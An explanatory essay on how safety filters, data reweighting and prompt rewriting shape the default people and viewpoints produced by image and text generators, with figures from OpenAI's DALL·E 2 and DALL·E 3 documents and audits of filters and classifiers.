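# How safety edits set default depictions and viewpoints in generative models

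## What a default is, and what can count as neutral

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other media in response to a written request, called a prompt. A safety edit is any change developers make to such a model to reduce harm or bias, such as removing pictures from the training data, altering prompts before the model processes them, adjusting the model's internal numbers, or training it to decline requests. The edit makes some outputs rarer or impossible, but the user still gets a response, and that response shows particular people in particular surroundings or presents a disputed question in a particular way. In February 2024, for example, Google's chatbot Gemini produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943, after Google had tuned it to show a range of people.

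A default is what a model produces when the user leaves a feature unspecified, such as a person's sex or a political stance. Safety edits shift defaults, on purpose or as a side effect. Whether a shift is an improvement depends on the baseline used to judge it, and the possible baselines conflict.

### From a request to a sample

A chat model generates its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text. After "The doctor said that", a model might give "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.3. Operators can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so it would choose "he" every time instead of 60% of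 the time.

Most text-to-image models work by diffusion. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) describes how generation starts from random noise. A neural network then repeatedly estimates the noise in the picture so that the software can remove some of it, and the prompt guides each step. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as an approximation of the probability distribution of its training pictures. A prompt therefore defines a distribution over pictures, and the random noise determines which one the user gets.

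An underspecified prompt leaves open a feature that the output must have. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, give the example "A robot and its pet in a tree", which doesn't specify the kind of pet, the perspective or the visual style, though any picture of the scene must have all three. Text can leave more unspecified (a story can go on for pages without revealing a doctor's sex), but a chat model still has to answer in some tone and put one argument before another.

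Yamamoto and colleagues studied when such features take shape. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from the image network's internal activity at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, the question was what colour the letter would be, and the correct answer was dark green. Answers about layout and lighting improved little after step 6, which suggests that those features settle early. Answers about clothing, hair and colour improved much more over the later steps.

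The parts of the network that produce unrequested features also seem to differ somewhat from those that produce requested ones. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them by sex, age and race, and looked for the layers whose activity best predicted the labels. The layers that relate parts of the image to one another predicted the labels better than the layers that bring in the prompt. They note that the same process that supplies a colour for "a photo of flowers" also supplies men for professional roles.

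*Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses a harsher term for such defaults, "attribute hallucination", and counts a tall, tiered, white wedding cake as an example. The term seems wrong for a single picture, since every cake has some colour, but it fits better when a model produces the same cake every time.

### Why removal is also addition

The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so if an edit lowers the probability of some outputs, the others together gain exactly what those lost. For example, an imaginary image model is given the prompt "a surgeon at work" 100 times. It produces 60 images of a man, 25 of a woman, and 15 of an open wound with no face in view. The developer wants to remove the wound images and can do this in several ways.

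| Edit | Man | Woman | Wound | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| Discard wound pictures and sample again | 70.6 | 29.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace them with a man in a white coat | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace them with a woman in a white coat | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline those requests | 60 | 25 | 0 | 15 |

Sampling again is the most hands-off of these. If the removed outputs had a total probability *r*, the probability of every remaining output *x* goes from *p*(*x*) to *p*(*x*)/(1 − *r*). Here, each probability is divided by 0.85, and the ratio of men to women stays at 2.4 to 1. But the ratio holds only because the wound pictures showed nobody's face. If most of them had shown women, discarding them would have unintentionally lowered the share of women among surgeons. OpenAI had this kind of problem when it filtered sexual images out of its training data (*DALL·E 3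 System Card*, 2023).

The bottom row belongs in the table because a refusal is also an output. It takes a share of the total probability, as any picture does, the user reads it, and it can be more common for some subjects than for others. Smith and colleagues cite a user who asked for a photo of "a person with bipolar disorder" and received a notice about content policy.

### "A doctor" against six baselines

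Calling a default biased or neutral means comparing it with a baseline. At least six baselines are possible: the unedited model, the training data, official statistics, equal shares, the user's own locality, and historical fact. They conflict even for the prompt "a doctor" with the United States as the country.

Even an unedited model, which seems the natural starting point, has no single default depiction. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) generated 500 images per wording with Stable Diffusion 1.4, by now an old model. "A portrait photo of a doctor" gave 3.8% women, "a photo of the face of a doctor" 33.7%, and "a photo of a doctor at work" 57.6%. Newer models differ just as widely from one another. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) ran six downloadable models on their own machines so that no company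 could add hidden instructions. Across five wordings, Qwen-Image's surgeons were all men, while FLUX.1-dev's averaged 77% women.

The training data give a steadier figure. Seshadri and colleagues sampled images from LAION, the public collection of web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion, and found that 40.8% of those with "doctor" in the caption showed women. But the data do not completely determine the model's behaviour. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found that a linear fit from co-occurrences in the data predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in Stable Diffusion and in CLIP, a related model that matches images with text.

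In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 annual averages, *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, women make up 41.7% of "other physicians", a group of 929,000 that excludes surgeons, radiologists and emergency physicians. That group is 65.5% White, 25.5% Asian and 5.6% Black; 6.6% are Hispanic, a category that overlaps with the others. Women make up 25.9% of surgeons. Using official statistics as a baseline still requires deciding whom to count. *Generative AI in Medicine* compared one set of AI images with both practising physicians and residents, the doctors still in specialist training. The images showed significantly too few women in 6 of 19 specialties and too many in 7 when compared with practising physicians, but too few in 12 when compared with residents.

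Equal shares would mean 50% women. For race, an equal share depends on the number of categories. It is 25% under the four categories Zaleska and colleagues use to sort faces, and about 14% under the seven used by Girrbach and colleagues. Both are far below the 65.5% of American physicians who are White. Defenders of equal shares respond that the workforce itself results from unequal chances. *FairT2I* (2025), which presents a debiasing method that can target either equal or real-world shares, states that real-world distributions "are not inherently fair". *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) uses the US census as its benchmark and acknowledges that this assumes a desired distribution.

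A user in Britain might expect British doctors. The General Medical Council's *More female than male doctors for first time ever in the UK* puts women at 50.04% of licensed doctors in February 2025, with 54.8% in Scotland and 47.3% in Wales. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Medical Council data shows women now make up 50.1 percent* (2026) also reports near parity. Using a local baseline requires guessing where the user is and how large a "locality" should be. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes letting users choose a uniform, regional or custom target.

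Historical fact matters when the request specifies a date. In 2011, women were 34% of American physicians and surgeons, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Women as a percent of total employed in selected occupations, 2011* (2012). The share approaches zero in earlier periods. British women could not attend medical school 150 years ago, according to the Medical Women's Federation's *Women doctors now in the majority across the UK*.

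Suppose now that a new model produces 45 women in every 100 pictures of a doctor.

| Baseline | Women (%) | Gap for a model at 45% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, "portrait photo" | 3.8 | +41.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, "at work" | 57.6 | −12.6 |
| Training images captioned "doctor" | 40.8 | +4.2 |
| US "other physicians", 2025 | 41.7 | +3.3 |
| Equal shares | 50 | −5 |
| Doctors in Scotland | 54.8 | −9.8 |
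| US physicians and surgeons, 2011 | 34 | +11 |

The model shows too many women or too few, depending on which row is the standard. An edit that moved it to 50% would reduce the bias by one standard and increase it by another. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, Gandhi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of the ophthalmologists in their AI images were men, compared with 71–73% in the profession, so the images were closer to parity but less faithful to the profession. They conclude that whether an image is biased depends on its use. An image meant to show the profession as it is should match workforce figures, while material meant to make students feel welcome can reasonably depart from them.

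A default can therefore carry a value judgement without being wrong. Choosing any baseline takes such a judgement, and a developer who leaves the model alone has accepted the baseline in the training data. OpenAI made its choice openly for DALL·E 3. When a prompt doesn't specify the make-up of a group, the company decided to show a more diverse mix, which it acknowledged might not match any actual region. An objection to that policy has to show more than that it is value-laden, for example that the default contradicts something the request states or implies, or that it serves the user's purpose badly.

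Some outputs are hard to defend under any of the conflicting baselines. Choi, Chung and Sun (2026), in *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, asked three image generators in 2024 for images of adult critical care physicians. In the United States, women are 27.3% of these physicians and 34.7% of the trainees. Midjourney 6.0 produced 9.3% women and DALL·E 3 produced 78.3%. Both figures are far from the workforce share, the trainee share and an equal split. In an even plainer case, Vandewiele and colleagues found no men in 3,000 images of nurses from six models.

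### The unmarked norm

Some defaults are hard to see as choices. Linguists explain part of this with markedness, in which one category needs an explicit sign and its counterpart does not. English speakers say "male nurse" but seldom "female nurse". *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger et al., 2026) takes the idea from the linguist Linda Waugh (1982) and its extension from grammar to social groups from the sociologist Wayne Brekhus (1998). In the social version, people treat dominant groups as the unnamed norm and label everyone else. Urman and colleagues examined how commercial systems rewrite prompts and found that, of the countries tested, rewrites of prompts naming the United States were closest to rewrites of prompts naming no country.

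Markedness also helps explain how a model can learn a narrower default than its data contain. In the training data that Seshadri and colleagues examined, 68% of captions for images of female mechanics indicated sex with an explicit word, pronoun or name, compared with 30% for male mechanics. Women made up 17.6% of all the mechanics but, by these figures, only about 9% of those whose captions did not indicate sex. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles those captions, so it leads the model towards the more male part of the data.

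Across 62 occupations, the generated images were on average 12.57 points further from an even split between men and women than the training images were. The gap shrank to 8.66 points when the researchers compared them only with training images whose captions did not indicate sex, and to 4.35 when those captions were also worded like the prompts. Much of the model's apparent exaggeration therefore comes from a mismatch between how people write captions and how they write prompts.

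The effect may reach objects as well. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compares images of cars, laptops, sofas and other goods generated from plain prompts with images of the same goods generated from prompts that name a demographic group. Images from the plain prompts were visually closest to those for middle-aged and White people (average distances of 0.222 and 0.234) and furthest from those for the elderly and women (0.302 and 0.295), though the differences are modest.

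### Three senses of "hidden"

Critics often call defaults hidden, and the word covers three situations that call for different evidence.

A developer may not know its model's defaults. OpenAI learned from an early trial of DALL·E 3 that the people in its images were mostly white, young and female, and only then changed how ChatGPT rewrites prompts. Before the trial, nobody could have disclosed the extent of the skew.

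A developer can also know about a default and not disclose it. This is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove from outside, because a skewed output looks the same whether or not the company knows about it. Proof would require internal documents, leaked instructions or an admission. Vandewiele and colleagues avoided commercial services partly because these conceal the instructions they add to prompts, so outsiders can know that hidden instructions exist without knowing what they contain.

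Finally, a developer can disclose a default that many users still cannot see when they use the system. Choi and colleagues suspected that a fairness adjustment explained why DALL·E 3 depicted many physicians as women or non-White, and wrote that the exact mechanism was not public. But OpenAI had described a likely part of it in a document published in October 2023, months before Choi and colleagues generated their images. OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was rewriting prompts to specify more diverse people. According to Urman and colleagues, rewritten prompts are typically visible to programmers who use such systems through a software interface, but not to people who use the web pages.

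## Filtering the training data

Filters that remove nudity or violence from the training data can also change how often different people appear in it. For example, discarding pictures of wounds could change the share of women among the surgeons shown. OpenAI documented an early case in 2022, when it described how it prepared the data for its image generator DALL·E 2.

### What DALL·E 2's filters removed

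OpenAI had hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet and wanted to remove those with graphic violence or sexual content. To find these images, it trained classifiers, which are programs that sort images into categories. For each category, staff wrote a specification and gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples. They then improved the classifiers by adding more labelled images. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged. To catch more violations, the team searched the data for images similar to known violations that the classifier tended to miss, and had people label those too.

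A classifier gives each image a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the filter discards an image. OpenAI set this threshold to catch nearly everything unwanted, even though this also discarded many harmless images. It reasoned that teaching a model something later with more data is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

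OpenAI then trained two versions of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL·E 2, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit and violent content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", which has nothing to do with sex or violence, the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced men almost exclusively.

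OpenAI gave no counts for those images, but it did report that filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 8.5% (0.86/0.94 ≈ 0.915), which seems too small to explain a shift from mostly men to almost only men. Perhaps the filters removed a larger share of the women in business settings, or perhaps the model exaggerated the change in its data, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

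OpenAI proposed two causes for the uneven removal. Web images may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have flagged harmless images of women more often than harmless images of men.

There is good evidence that other classifiers have the second problem. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three classifiers for "not safe for work" (NSFW) images on photographs they treated as safe, so every flag counted as an error. On one collection of web photographs, a classifier released with the LAION-5B dataset wrongly flagged 18.5% of the images of women and 0.7% of the images of men. The gap was much smaller for the other two classifiers (1.2% against 0.2%, and 5.5% against 4.1%), and on a second collection one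 of them flagged men and women at almost the same rate. They also mapped the pixels that most influenced the decisions, which were often in women's faces. In one picture, the classifier's decision depended mostly on a woman's face, although the man beside her showed much more skin.

### Reweighting what was left

OpenAI's correction changed how much the remaining images counted in training, without restoring the removed ones. In OpenAI's example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If the dataset starts with 100 of each, 50 cats and 25 dogs remain, and a model trained on them would probably produce too many cats. The developer can fix this by multiplying the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, by 2 on each dog picture, which has the same effect as including each dog picture twice.

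Real data have too many categories to list by hand, so OpenAI estimated the weights with another classifier. It drew images equally from the unfiltered and filtered datasets and trained the classifier to guess which dataset each image came from. Let *p*ᵤ(*x*) be how common images like *x* are in the unfiltered data, and *p*_f(*x*) how common they are in the filtered data. Because the two datasets supply equal numbers of examples, Bayes' rule gives:

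P(unfiltered|*x*) = *p*ᵤ(*x*) / (*p*ᵤ(*x*) + *p*_f(*x*))

P(filtered|*x*) = *p*_f(*x*) / (*p*ᵤ(*x*) + *p*_f(*x*))

An image's weight is the probability that it came from the unfiltered data divided by the probability that it came from the filtered data, which equals *p*ᵤ(*x*)/*p*_f(*x*). Multiplying the filtered frequency *p*_f(*x*) by this weight gives *p*ᵤ(*x*), the frequency before filtering. If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

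Applied to the cats and dogs, the formula gives:

| | Share before filtering | Share after filtering | Probability of "unfiltered" | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 1/2 |
| Dogs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

A dog again counts twice as much as a cat.

The method works only if the second classifier is fairly weak. A classifier that identified exactly which images the filters reject would give every remaining image the same weight, and the correction would do nothing. If the filters removed 5% of the data, for example, that weight would be 0.95, because the removal raises each remaining image's share equally. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier, built on a small CLIP model, that could recognize broad categories such as "dog" but could not reliably predict whether the filters would reject a particular image of a dog.

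After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, its outputs were much closer to the unfiltered model's on the examples that had revealed the problem. In the weighted captions, the drop for "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% drop for "man" became a 1% rise. OpenAI's sentence lists the two words in the opposite order from the figures, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer* pairs the words and figures as above.

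The correction uses the mix of people in the unfiltered web data as its baseline. The unfiltered model already produced more men than women for "a ceo", and OpenAI expected that most of this came from the training data, so a perfect correction would fully restore that skew. OpenAI said it aimed only to stop the filtered model from being more biased than the unfiltered one, and left the biases of the original data aside as a harder problem. This choice is defensible, since there is no reason for a filter meant to remove nudity and violence to change the ratio of men to women among CEOs in either direction.

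Reweighting also can't restore variety. Giving the remaining pictures of women more weight in training compensates for their smaller number, but it doesn't bring back clothes, poses or settings that appeared only in the rejected pictures.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for particularly important subcategories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI said it made these changes because they enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against producing images of women, who were over-represented among the images that the sexual-content filters had removed.

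OpenAI did not publish a before-and-after audit of this change, so its effect on the pictures is unknown. The mostly female images from the early trial aren't enough to establish that effect, since many other parts of the system could have caused the skew.

Data filtering also didn't fully solve the original problem. The early version could still turn harmless prompts into suggestive pictures, especially of women. One such prompt described a woman called Sarah looking shocked, with her mouth open. OpenAI handled these cases during image generation. If a classifier flagged a picture, the system generated another while steering away from whatever had triggered the flag.

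### A quality filter with similar effects

Developers also filter data for quality, and this can remove far more than a safety filter does. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited such a filter in DataComp, a public benchmark for building image datasets. After a separate NSFW filter runs, DataComp's quality filter uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its text and keeps the top 30%. Hong and colleagues repeated the CLIP step on 12.8 million image–text pairs and compared how much of each group's data it kept.

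| Data | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 30 |
| English text | 48 |
| Other common languages | 0–35 |
| Women aged 40–49 / men aged 40–49 | 20 / 28 |
| Women aged 60–69 / men aged 60–69 | 22 / 28 |
| Black women / Black men | 29 / 35 |
| Stock photo sites | 65 |
| Social networks | 15 |

Among roughly 11,000 images with a single detected face, men outnumbered women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because the filter removed a larger share of women, who were already the smaller group. But among people under 20, the filter kept girls' pictures slightly more often than boys'.

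Pass rates for text with identity words ranged from about 70% to about 30%. Text that mentioned gay, lesbian, transgender or homosexual people was among the least likely to pass the filter, and rates for "Christian" and "Latinx" were also low. Text with the word "person" passed more often if it also mentioned men than if it mentioned women, which fits the idea that men are treated as the default.

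Pass rates were not always higher for dominant groups than for marginalised ones. By race, pictures of Asian people had the lowest pass rate and pictures of White people the second lowest, while pictures of Black people had the highest. Western countries generally had higher pass rates, but among countries hosting the websites, India had the highest (43%) and Japan the lowest (10%).

Hong and colleagues inferred these groups from keywords and automatic face analysis, both of which make mistakes, and they did not train an image generator to see how its defaults changed. Some of the differences may also come from how carefully different websites describe their pictures. Still, stock photographs passed the filter more than four times as often as pictures from social networks, so a model trained on the filtered data learns relatively more from staged commercial pictures and less from pictures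 people post themselves.

### Word lists and dialect

Similar problems appeared earlier in text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a large collection of English web pages used to train Google's T5 language model. C4's creators had discarded every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions and included "sex" as well as slurs.

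Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the pages discarded by the word list into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law and politics. Of the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. In a sample they read by hand, most of the discarded pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" were offensive or sexual, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither, and several of these discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage.

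The differences by dialect were larger. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets assigned the dialect labels, so they are only rough for web pages. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of the pages. Based on the removal rates, its share would have been only about 0.11% without the list, so the web crawl had hardly any of it to begin with. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web data.

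A more sophisticated method can have the same problem if its examples of offensive language are biased. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less offensive. One trained the model further on inoffensive text. The others used a classifier or a second language model to steer or select its output.

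The measure was perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on inoffensive tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on inoffensive tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With another method, at the strongest setting tested, that ratio approached 400. Human raters also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more when the prompt was in African American English.

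Xu and colleagues traced this to the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for offensive language, and many offensive comments are aimed at minorities, so words for those groups become statistically associated with abuse. GPT-2 is an old model and the exact figures are out of date, but a filter trained today on labels with the same errors would learn the same association.

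### Filters since 2025

Recent work on text suggests that safety filters can have little average effect on who is mentioned. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to English web pages from August 2024. They counted how many mentions of named people with Wikipedia pages each filter removed, grouping the people by sex and origin. The "post-colonial" origin group covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

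| Filter | Western men (% removed) | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
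| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The safety filters, in the first five rows, generally remove women more than men, as Stranisci and Hardmeier stress, but they remove so few of either that the overall mix barely changes. By their figures, women account for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's word list, the harshest of the five. The quality filters, in the last two rows, have a larger effect in the opposite direction. The one based on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had recommended, raises women's share to 24.7%.

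The safety filters had a clearer effect on which women remained. Among Western women, they most often removed pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the five most common before filtering. The men they removed had much the same occupations as men in the data as a whole.

Even people who read the text disagree about whether such removals are a loss. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares human judgements with those of four training-data filters. It reports that, in a set of 500 sentences, annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. But they also saw harm in some sentences that the filters let through. All four filters passed an advertisement for webcam performers that one annotator considered objectifying. Removing such material would protect women from that portrayal, but it would also remove evidence that sex work is an occupation.

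These text studies measure what filters remove from the data, not what a model trained on the remaining data writes. Outside researchers also have to use substitutes for companies' filters because developers now seldom release the details, according to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets in which between 0% and 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe. On a test made up mostly of prompts meant to provoke unsafe pictures, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. Removing the unsafe pictures did not measurably reduce quality, but the quality scores covered only realism, fit to the prompt and general appeal, not who was in the pictures. OpenAI's filtered GLIDE could have done well on all three while depicting CEOs only as men.

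Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, show how an overall score can miss such changes. They trained models on two datasets, with and without pictures of children. Removing these pictures is a proposed way to stop models from producing abuse imagery. A standard quality score hardly changed. They also ran the prompts "woman", "mother" and "playground" 50 times each, with the same random starting points for every model. The mothers generated after filtering looked older on both datasets. On the dataset limited to pictures with faces, playgrounds also became harder to produce, probably because most of the people photographed in playgrounds are children, and women and mothers looked more like paintings and less like photographs.

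To test whether these changes came from a filter removing too many pictures of adults by mistake, Creţu and colleagues tried filters that made fewer such mistakes. On the dataset of faces, mothers no longer looked significantly older. On the other dataset, the more precise filter caused two new problems: the model produced fewer playgrounds, and its images of mothers looked less like photographs. They expect that a larger dataset would make playgrounds easier to produce again but would not remove the shift in how mothers look. Young mothers are more likely than older ones to be photographed with a child, so removing pictures of children removes a larger share of the young mothers, whatever the size of the dataset.

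## Rewriting the user's prompt

Prompt rewriting changes the user's request and, unlike filtering, does not affect what the model learns. The developer adds a step, usually run by a language model, that inserts words into the prompt before the image model receives it. For example, "a firefighter" might become "a South Asian female firefighter". OpenAI began doing this with DALL·E 2 in July 2022, and its later image systems and Google's Imagen also rewrite prompts.

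### How added words change the mix

Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the system adds attribute *a*, such as "woman", to a prompt. The user then gets images from this distribution:

*p*_new(image | prompt) = Σₐ *q*(*a*) · *p*(image | prompt + *a*)

Suppose an image model shows a woman in 5% of its pictures of "a firefighter", and the system adds "woman" to half of the prompts and "man" to the other half. If the model always follows the added word, 50% of the pictures show women. The result would be the same if the original figure were 1% or 90%, so the developer doesn't need to know how skewed the model is.

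But models don't always follow the added word. In *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023), 5% of DALL·E 2's images for prompts that named a sex showed the other sex, and "black mail carrier" sometimes produced a white person. Stable Diffusion ignored such words more often. If the firefighter model showed a man 10% of the time when the added word was "woman", and never made the opposite mistake, 45% of its images would show women.

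The added word can also change more than the attribute it names. A picture generated from "a female firefighter" may not look like the women the model occasionally produces for "a firefighter". Park, An and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* that the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, though it mentioned neither race nor hair.

The developer has to make two value choices. One is the mix *q*, which could follow a country's population, the world's population or equal shares. The other is the rule for which prompts to change. If *q* is 50% women but the rule applies to only 40% of the firefighter requests, and the unchanged requests produce 5% women, the overall share of women is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

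*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024) describes a system that rewrites prompts by a published rule. GPT-4 checks whether the prompt mentions a profession or a social media influencer, whether it gives the person's sex, and whether it includes "any country, nationality, or race or ethnicity". The system then adds a random sex or race where one is missing. Because the last check accepts a country in place of a race, the system would apparently add a sex but no race to "a doctor in Brazil", although Brazilians are of many races.

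### DALL·E 2 and the unfinished signs

On 18 July 2022, OpenAI announced a "new technique" to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". The technique applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI didn't explain how it worked. The only result the company gave was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

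That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the two percentages behind it, the prompts or the number of users. If it is a ratio of two percentages, at most about 8% of users can have reported diversity before the change, since 12 times anything larger exceeds 100%. The figure also measures whether people noticed diversity, not whether the images matched the world's population, so a system that overshot that target could have scored just as well.

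Users worked out the method within hours of the announcement. *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) describes how Andy Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". If the system added words to the end of the prompt, they would complete the phrase and appear on the sign. The resulting images showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black", "Asian" and "Africa".

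New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports similar tests by Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. The prompt "A person holding a sign that says" produced a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK", and a version asking for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at Berkeley, told the magazine that coherent text rarely appears in generated images unless it is in the prompt.

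An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the practice to New Scientist. If a prompt described a generic person, the system added a race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". This describes *q* in outline but omits the racial categories and the numbers. Using the world's population matters a great deal for a user in the United States. *Unveiling Bias* (Cordero, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts the White share at about 15% of the world's population and 60–72% of the US population.

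So OpenAI had disclosed that it was intervening and for which prompts, but not that it was adding words to them. Offert and Phan acknowledge that the pictures became more evenly distributed by gender and race, but they object that OpenAI "did not fix the model but the user" and so concealed the model's bias toward whiteness instead of confronting it. The bias did remain in the model, and would reappear whenever the rule missed a prompt. But rewriting has a practical advantage over changing the model, since anyone who can see the rewritten prompt can read exactly what the developer added.

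### DALL·E 3's prompt transformation

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI used ChatGPT to rewrite the user's request as a longer, more detailed prompt. According to OpenAI's system card, this "prompt transformation" added details to make vague requests more interesting, described branded objects generically, removed the names of public figures and gave the people depicted specific attributes.

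Even removing a name requires a substitute description. In the card's examples, Kim Jong-un became "a political leader" and LeBron James became "a professional basketball player". Only Nelson Mandela's description, "a well-respected elderly black politician", included race and age.

OpenAI tuned the instructions on people's attributes in response to the skew in its early trial. It also noticed that the pictures generally tended towards a Western point of view, and that repeating a vague prompt could produce very similar ones. To remedy this, it used "grounding", which means specifying what the user had left open. The system was supposed to do this only for prompts that needed it.

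The early versions did it too often, which OpenAI called "over-grounding". They changed details the user had given, added people to scenes and gave human characteristics to things that weren't human. In one example, they added a middle-aged Filipino man with curly dark hair and a young white woman with freckles to a picture of tiny potato kings at a palace made of potatoes. In another, adding the single word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man.

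Leaving a person unspecified also had side effects. OpenAI tried a prompt in which a woman played the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, but when it called him African, her appearance did not tend to match his.

OpenAI compared six configurations by how well they followed its guidelines. In some, a second language model rewrote ChatGPT's prompt again.

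| Second rewriting step | Score with untuned instructions to ChatGPT | Score with tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (released version) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's "idealized behavior", and OpenAI warns that they are meaningful only relative to one another. Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, and a second rewrite raised it by between 10.3 and 13.1. OpenAI nonetheless released the version without the second rewrite, because a second step would add delay and complexity. As a result, the default that users received fell well short of the behaviour OpenAI considered ideal.

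OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases and conflict with what the user wants, and that the resulting mix might not match any actual region.

Cordero and colleagues' results fit that admission. They generated 2,800 images with DALL·E 3 from 28 prompts that named no country, and one researcher labelled the people by sex and apparent race. White people made up 47%, Asian people 22%, Middle Eastern people 11%, Black people 7% and Latin people 6%. The White share is lower than in the US population, far higher than in the world population, and more than twice the 20% that an equal split among the five groups would give.

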